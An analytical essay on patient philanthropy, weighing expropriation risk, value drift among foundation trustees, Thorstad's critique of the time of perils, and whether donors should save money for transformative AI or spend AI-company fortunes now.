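Gwern thinks great fortunes attract people who try to seize them. The Catholic Church owned roughly a quarter of England before the Crown took much of its property in the 16th century, and Japan's Buddhist monasteries grew into military powers before the warlord Oda Nobunaga crushed several of them. Trammell pointed to pogroms as evidence that people without great fortunes suffer too. Gwern replied that the poor have almost nothing to take, so pogroms are weak evidence about the risk to wealth.

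Bouchard puts the chance of a ban at about 100%, even in countries like England, if foundations become as rich and powerful as simple extrapolation implies. But Bouchard also says that an argument should stop, or at least slow down, when it depends on a number nobody can know, and this guess is such a number. The guess assumes enormous growth, so it gives little reason to expect a ban on small funds.

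The American evidence on expropriation is mixed. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank that urges donors to set time limits on their foundations, says that in the 1950s a congressional committee proposed a 25-year limit for all foundations. The Senate's version of the 1969 tax act included a 40-year limit, but after heavy lobbying, negotiators from the two houses dropped it and kept the payout requirement instead. In June 2021 two senators introduced a bill to speed up spending from donor-advised funds, but Congress did not pass it. The EA Forum's index *Patient altruism* lists a post from that month called "US bill limiting patient philanthropy?"

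Other changes have made long-lived funds easier to create. By 2022, 40 American states had ended or limited the rule against perpetuities, according to The Conversation's *Dead billionaires whose foundations are thriving today can thank Henry VIII*. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), a law professor's study of American foundations, argues that tax subsidies become more valuable the longer a charity leaves its money unspent, so the law encourages saving. Lawmakers have so far regulated large foundations without confiscating them. But no foundation has grown for centuries, so this record does not show what lawmakers would do about one that had.

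Suppose h does rise with size, starting at 1% for a fund of $1 billion and increasing by one percentage point each time the fund grows tenfold. At 5% a year, tenfold growth takes 46 years, so after 92 years the fund holds $100 billion and h is 3%. If δ is 3%, the fund should stop waiting then. Waiting will have multiplied expected value by about 2.5, compared with about six if h had stayed at 1%.

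On these assumptions, the risk from size limits how large a fund should grow, but does not rule out saving. A fund of $3.25 million, like the one Founders Pledge runs, is far below that limit. The risk is a greater problem for Trammell's more ambitious plan of paying other funders to delay their spending, because that plan works only if the fund becomes large, when the risk would be highest.

### What managers do after the founder dies

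The best-known evidence on value drift comes from Francie Ostrower, a public policy professor at the University of Texas, who surveyed 850 American foundations in 2007 and 2008. Among foundations whose donors had died, 91% of those with a limited life said that following the founding donor's wishes was very important, compared with 65% of perpetual foundations. Capital Research Center quotes her as saying that the difference remained after she controlled for the foundations' size and age.

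This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 8% of the sample, or about 68 foundations, had set a time limit, and some of those still had living donors. Donors who care most about having their wishes followed may be more likely both to set limits and to choose loyal trustees, in which case the limit itself may have no effect. Ostrower also measured what managers say they value, not how they spend the money.

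A single survey also doesn't give a yearly rate. If the other 35% of perpetual foundations had all drifted, and the donors of all perpetual foundations had died an average of 30 years before the survey, the loss would be roughly 1.4% a year, less than half of a 3% δ. But the 30 years is an invented figure, and managers who call the founder's wishes very important may still interpret them freely.

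Tax returns show behaviour more directly. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* finds that when a foundation's last living donor dies, its administrative costs rise by about 12% relative to its grants, and the share of assets it spends each year falls by about 7%, for example from 6% to about 5.6%. These changes are modest, and a patient founder might even welcome the slower spending. But they appear as soon as no donor is left to object, which suggests that the managers' preferences had differed from the donors' all along.

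The most likely form of drift in a fund that saves for a special moment may be that its managers never spend the money. Edward Filene, a department-store owner, gave money to the Twentieth Century Fund in 1922 and wrote a year later that he did not want it to be perpetual. He allowed the trustees to spend the capital from 1947 onwards. The fund still exists as the Century Foundation. Capital Research Center lists several other foundations whose founders let the trustees spend everything, and none of the trustees did. Each foundation may have had good reasons, but the Patient Philanthropy Fund depends on a committee being willing to spend everything, perhaps centuries from now.

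Some value drift is desirable, however. In his case for waiting, MacAskill assumes that later people will know more and have better values. A fund that had followed its founder's wishes exactly since 1600 might still be paying for protection against witches. Donors who accept MacAskill's argument should want their successors to disagree with them when the successors have good reasons.

### Discretion, commitment and spending early

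Jason, one of Bouchard's commenters, suggests that a fund can respond to danger before it arrives. Many political and technological changes happen gradually, so trustees who expect serious disruption within 10 or 20 years can start spending. Some foundations have sped up their spending, as the MacArthur Foundation did when federal cuts hit charities.

The benefit depends on how often the warning comes in time. Suppose that δ and h are both 3%, so that waiting a century gains nothing. If the trustees foresee half of all losses and spend the whole fund effectively just before they occur, the expected value rises from 1 to 2.5. But they would have to spend it quickly, perhaps while many other foundations were doing the same. Warnings also help little against value drift, since the people who would have to give them are the ones whose aims have changed.

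A legal commitment to a fixed purpose protects against drift but can leave a fund with nothing useful to spend its money on. Franklin's loans were for young craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship, and such craftsmen became scarce as factories replaced workshops. Robert Richard Randall, who died in 1801, left his Manhattan farm to support a home for retired sailors. By 1929 the land was worth over $30 million, far more than the sailors could need. Courts can sometimes change a purpose that has become impossible, but that takes time and leaves the decision to a judge.

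Trustees with broad discretion to fund anything that improves the long-term future can drop a cause that no longer matters, but they can also adopt whatever is popular among people like themselves. Gwern made the same point, arguing that a loose charter lets others take over an organisation, while a rigid one can hold it to its original aim until the organisation is useless. Founders Pledge tries to combine a stated aim with discretion by using a special trust, in which a committee of "purpose-aligned experts" decides when and how to pursue the aim. This may work well while the founders are choosing the experts, but later the committee's idea of who is aligned will have drifted too.

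A spending deadline reduces both risks. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, ordered his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death because he believed that ageing trustees care more about preserving money than using it. The fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline. In surveys cited by Pathstone's *Rethinking Perpetuity* (2025), the share of family foundations that plan to spend everything rose from 9% in 2020 to 13%, though a 2008 survey had found 12%.

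But a shorter wait earns less. With δ at 3% and h at 1%, waiting 25 years multiplies expected value by about 1.6, compared with 7.4 for a century. A donor who expects an unusually good opportunity within those 25 years gives up much less by limiting the wait.

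## Saving for transformative AI

Donors who expect an exceptionally good opportunity in the next few decades usually have transformative AI in mind. Saving for it makes sense only if they are right that a pivotal period is coming, notice when it arrives, and still have time to spend the money well. Thorstad has mainly questioned whether such a period is coming.

### Thorstad on the time of perils

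Many people who work to prevent human extinction believe that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. They think the risk of extinction is high now, because technology has grown faster than our ability to manage it, but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that this view is probably false, and that if it is, preventing extinction is worth much less than they think.

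The argument starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in each. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, without changing later risks, adds a tenth of a century's value. The gain is the same at any level of risk, because people who escape a large danger this century face the same danger in the next.

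A time of perils changes the result. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth only three. If the later risk is 1% a century, it is worth less than two, even if the dangerous period lasts only two centuries.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would reduce the risk so much. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument, but objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most people worried about extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes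 this century at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six.

The paper sets aside a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every risk. A donor saving for AI may be relying on this. Thorstad has not refuted this donor's case, but the donor still needs to explain why such an authority would keep the risk low for thousands of years.

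The same formulas can be used to compare spending now with saving. Suppose that cutting the risk by a tenth costs the same in every century. With two centuries of peril, the cut is worth 160 centuries if someone makes it in either of them, but only about 0.06 in the third, after allowing for the chance that nobody survives. A fund that waits until then loses almost all of the cut's value. If the risk instead stays at 20% forever, the cut is worth 0.1 centuries now and 0.064 in the third century, and two centuries of investment returns would easily make up the difference.

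Thorstad's argument therefore removes the deadline for spending. It counts against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority, because it lowers the value of preventing extinction at any date. It does not count against saving in general, since Trammell's argument from time preference also applies to grants to poor people. A donor could accept everything in Thorstad's paper and still save to make them.

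Thorstad's doubts about the "singularity hypothesis" bear more directly on saving. According to this hypothesis, the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours. If the hypothesis is wrong, donors have less reason to expect a short period in which money can do extraordinary good. In an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that people now defend a weaker version without admitting that it is different. But the weaker version is enough for most donors, since AI could transform the economy without such accelerating growth in intelligence.

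Thorstad also worries that effective altruists have moved large sums to AI safety from charities that can save a life for about $5,000. Money that sits in a fund doesn't reach those charities either. At that price, the Patient Philanthropy Fund's $3.25 million could save about 650 lives now.

### Recognising the moment

MacAskill's change of mind suggests that a donor may get some warning. In 2020 he doubted that we live at the hinge of history. By 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. A donor who had followed his earlier advice and invested in 2020 would still have had time to spend the money.

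But the warning may not be clear enough to act on. Trammell told Vox, in remarks quoted by Inside Philanthropy (2021), that the Patient Philanthropy Fund would do the most good after "either a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". AI may bring both a spike in need and a large rise in funding. The fund's committee would have to decide which matters more, and could reasonably keep waiting until the new money ran out.

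Events may also move too fast for philanthropists to spend their savings well. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have to be resolved in little more than a day. Trustees can sell shares in that time, but they can't create a competent charity.

### How AI timelines changed the advice

In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, replied to people who had concluded from Trammell's work that anyone who cares about the far future should save. He thought this did not follow, because much of what looks like spending is investment. Paying for research, books or training can bring a cause more money and more capable people later. A project that returned 100,000 times its cost after a century would have an annual return of about 12%, much higher than that of shares. Cotton-Barratt suggested that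 work on better voting systems or against corruption might have roughly this kind of return. He thought the case for saving was slightly stronger for donors who expect a critical period soon, partly because they may need cash quickly.

A commenter objected that no movement can outgrow the economy forever, so spending early only brings its period of fast growth forward. The commenter then noted that this can still be worthwhile if recruits go on to save for the same aims. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore also depends on how much values drift, though among recruits rather than trustees.

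Tristan Cook, who has studied how fast funders of AI safety should spend, named AI timelines as the main reason to spend sooner. If he thought human-level AI was unlikely this century, he would want effective altruists to spend less now. But he also listed beliefs that favour saving even when AI is close, such as that excellent opportunities will appear just before it arrives, or that money will remain useful afterwards.

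Forecast dates have since moved much closer to the present. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. These are different milestones, so the two forecasts differ by less than the gap between their dates.

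Even Erdil's date is only 14 years away. If the chance of full automation were the same every year, it would be about 5%, and the chance of a century without it would be under 1%. What a donor should do depends on whether money stays useful after AI arrives. If money becomes useless, the 5% is part of the hazard rate and alone exceeds a δ of 3%, so the donor should spend now. If money becomes more useful, a near date is a reason to save it.

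### Three possible dates

The table shows what ordinary investments would gain if δ is 3%, h is 1% and AI doesn't change how much good a dollar does.

| When AI arrives | Chance of losing the fund first | Expected good, relative to giving now |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 3% | 1.06 |
| In 14 years | 13% | 1.32 |
| In 100 years | 63% | 7.4 |

A gain of 6% is too small to decide whether to wait a few years, so the argument for waiting depends on AI shares. MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both at the research group Forethought, argue in a 2026 podcast that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that the market has not priced this in. They think donors should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI. Charities could then use AI workers and would no longer struggle to hire. MacAskill worries, however, that giving away large sums well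 may require real-world learning that no amount of thinking can speed up. Both consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

Carol N (2026) replied on behalf of the funding platform Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure is 30–50%, mainly because other donors own AI shares too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion now and provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the other donors' money will have grown tenfold too, and $10 billion may be only 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

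If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of funding, waiting does a fiftieth as much good as giving now. That is a strong assumption, because it implies that the total good would not change if every donor gave twice as much. AI might also create many more useful things to fund. If it increased them fiftyfold, waiting would do as much good as giving now, but neither side has good evidence about how large the increase would be.

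The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their percentages. MacAskill accepts Cotton-Barratt's point that the best grants now are often those that help donors give more effectively later. Carol N thinks there are many more such grants, since new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust. Her example of $20 billion spent on the 2026 American elections is less helpful, because American charities are not allowed to fund election campaigns.

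The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on the reply, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that by the time the donor spends, either we will have lost or we will be winning and have plenty of funding. Carol N answered that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so money could still matter a great deal after the risk of extinction has passed.

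Over three years at an h of 1%, a fund loses only about 3% of its expected value, so expropriation and value drift hardly matter unless AI makes them much more likely. But the fund's holders are no more accountable than before. If their shares grow 10- to 100-fold, they gain in a few years what would take 47 to 94 years at 5%, and legislators have far less time to respond. According to Carol N, MacAskill also suggests that donors could let an "aligned AI" run their foundations. The people affected would then find it even harder to question whoever makes the decisions.

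American law already limits this plan for private foundations, which must pay out 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that paid out only this minimum would give away about 15% of its assets in three years, three times MacAskill's figure. Donor-advised funds are not subject to this requirement.

If transformative AI arrives in 2040, saving until then gains about a third over spending now, provided the trustees recognise the moment and spend in time. If they would otherwise waste the money, waiting is worthwhile only if they have at least a 76% chance of succeeding. That threshold falls to 15% if a dollar does five times as much good in the pivotal period. The case for saving over decades therefore depends much more on how good the opportunity is than on investment returns.

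Thorstad's other objections matter more over this period. An h of 1% reduces the fund's expected value by 13%, and the payout requirement would make a private foundation give away about half of what it would otherwise hold. Trustees could also lose interest in AI in that time, or become so attached to the fund that they treat every warning as a false alarm. But donors have time to give outsiders seats on the board, which would answer part of the accountability objection.

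If Thorstad is right to doubt that AI will soon transform the world, and it does not do so this century, the original case for saving becomes stronger and Cook's main reason for spending sooner disappears. But accountability, expropriation and value drift also matter most in this scenario. Thorstad's doubts about AI are consistent with his objections to perpetual funds, but only the objections give donors a reason not to save.

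### Spending the AI fortunes

The founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Other shareholders have promised donations, but many cannot easily sell their shares until the company goes public, which it had not done by mid-November 2026.

In a July 2026 conversation in Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger estimated that Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation together have perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy. Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety and global health. If these donors and the foundation gave away 10% a year, the $40 billion would equal the annual giving of five Gates Foundations, but would add less than 10% to American charitable giving. Berger stressed that the total depends on the volatile valuations of two companies.

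Rob Reich, the other speaker, thought the money might arrive much more slowly. Rich Americans in earlier booms gave only 1–1.5% a year, which would be $4–6 billion here. Reich said wealth advisers were encouraging Anthropic's employees to leave their money in donor-advised funds. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average, but Reich pointed out that, despite this average, some accounts pay out nothing for decades.

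The OpenAI Foundation, one of the world's largest charities, has about half of the $400 billion and has pledged to give away $1 billion in 2026. That is about 0.5% of its assets, within the 1% limit that the Patient Philanthropy Fund sets itself while it waits. Berger expects the 5% requirement to apply to the foundation eventually, which would raise its giving to about $10 billion a year. Until then, the foundation is saving nearly all its assets, whether or not its managers accept Trammell's argument.

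Reich thinks people who expect transformative AI soon should spend quickly, because a world of abundance would have fewer problems for charity to solve. That assumes the abundance reaches everyone. Forethought raises the possibility that only a small elite will have access to the best AI advice, in which case donors would still have plenty of problems to work on.

Existing donors face a different choice. In late 2025, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether these donors should spend their reserves before the Anthropic money arrived or keep saving. Trammell's model of patient and impatient funders supports spending. The new donors will pay for the later years whatever happens, so money is scarcest now, and even a patient donor should spend now. Berger said that Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster partly for this reason.

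The danger of spending ahead is that the expected money never comes. Effective altruists expected huge sums from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, but it collapsed that November. One forum member thought things might have gone better if they had listened to Trammell and saved much of the FTX money, but the exchange's creditors would probably have pursued savings as well as grants. Suppose a dollar saved for later does half as much good as a dollar spent today if the Anthropic money arrives, and 1.5 times as much if it doesn't and charities start to close. Spending ahead is then better if the money is more likely than not to arrive.

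### When safety funding depends on AI shares

A forum commenter warned that charities might avoid work that could upset donors from AI companies. The clearest example is campaigning to pause AI development, which could reduce the value of the donors' shares. Grantmakers might turn down such work without anyone asking them to, and researchers might stop writing in favour of it. The commenter proposed that charities at least disclose how much of their funding comes from people with large stakes in AI.

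Disclosure would help outsiders judge a charity's advice, but it would not change the incentive. Giving the shares to a foundation would not change it either, because the foundation would then depend on their price. If it held $10 billion in AI shares and expected them to grow tenfold, a safety law that halved their future value would cost it $50 billion in later grants. Its trustees might support the law anyway, but they would have to accept a smaller budget to do so.

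Waiting makes this conflict worse. Under MacAskill's plan, donors would hold AI shares during the years when governments may have to decide whether to slow the technology down. Mowshowitz adds that buying the shares may speed up the development that donors want to make safe. Donors could avoid most of these problems by switching to an index fund with fewer AI companies, but they would then give up much of the 10- to 100-fold return that was supposed to justify waiting.
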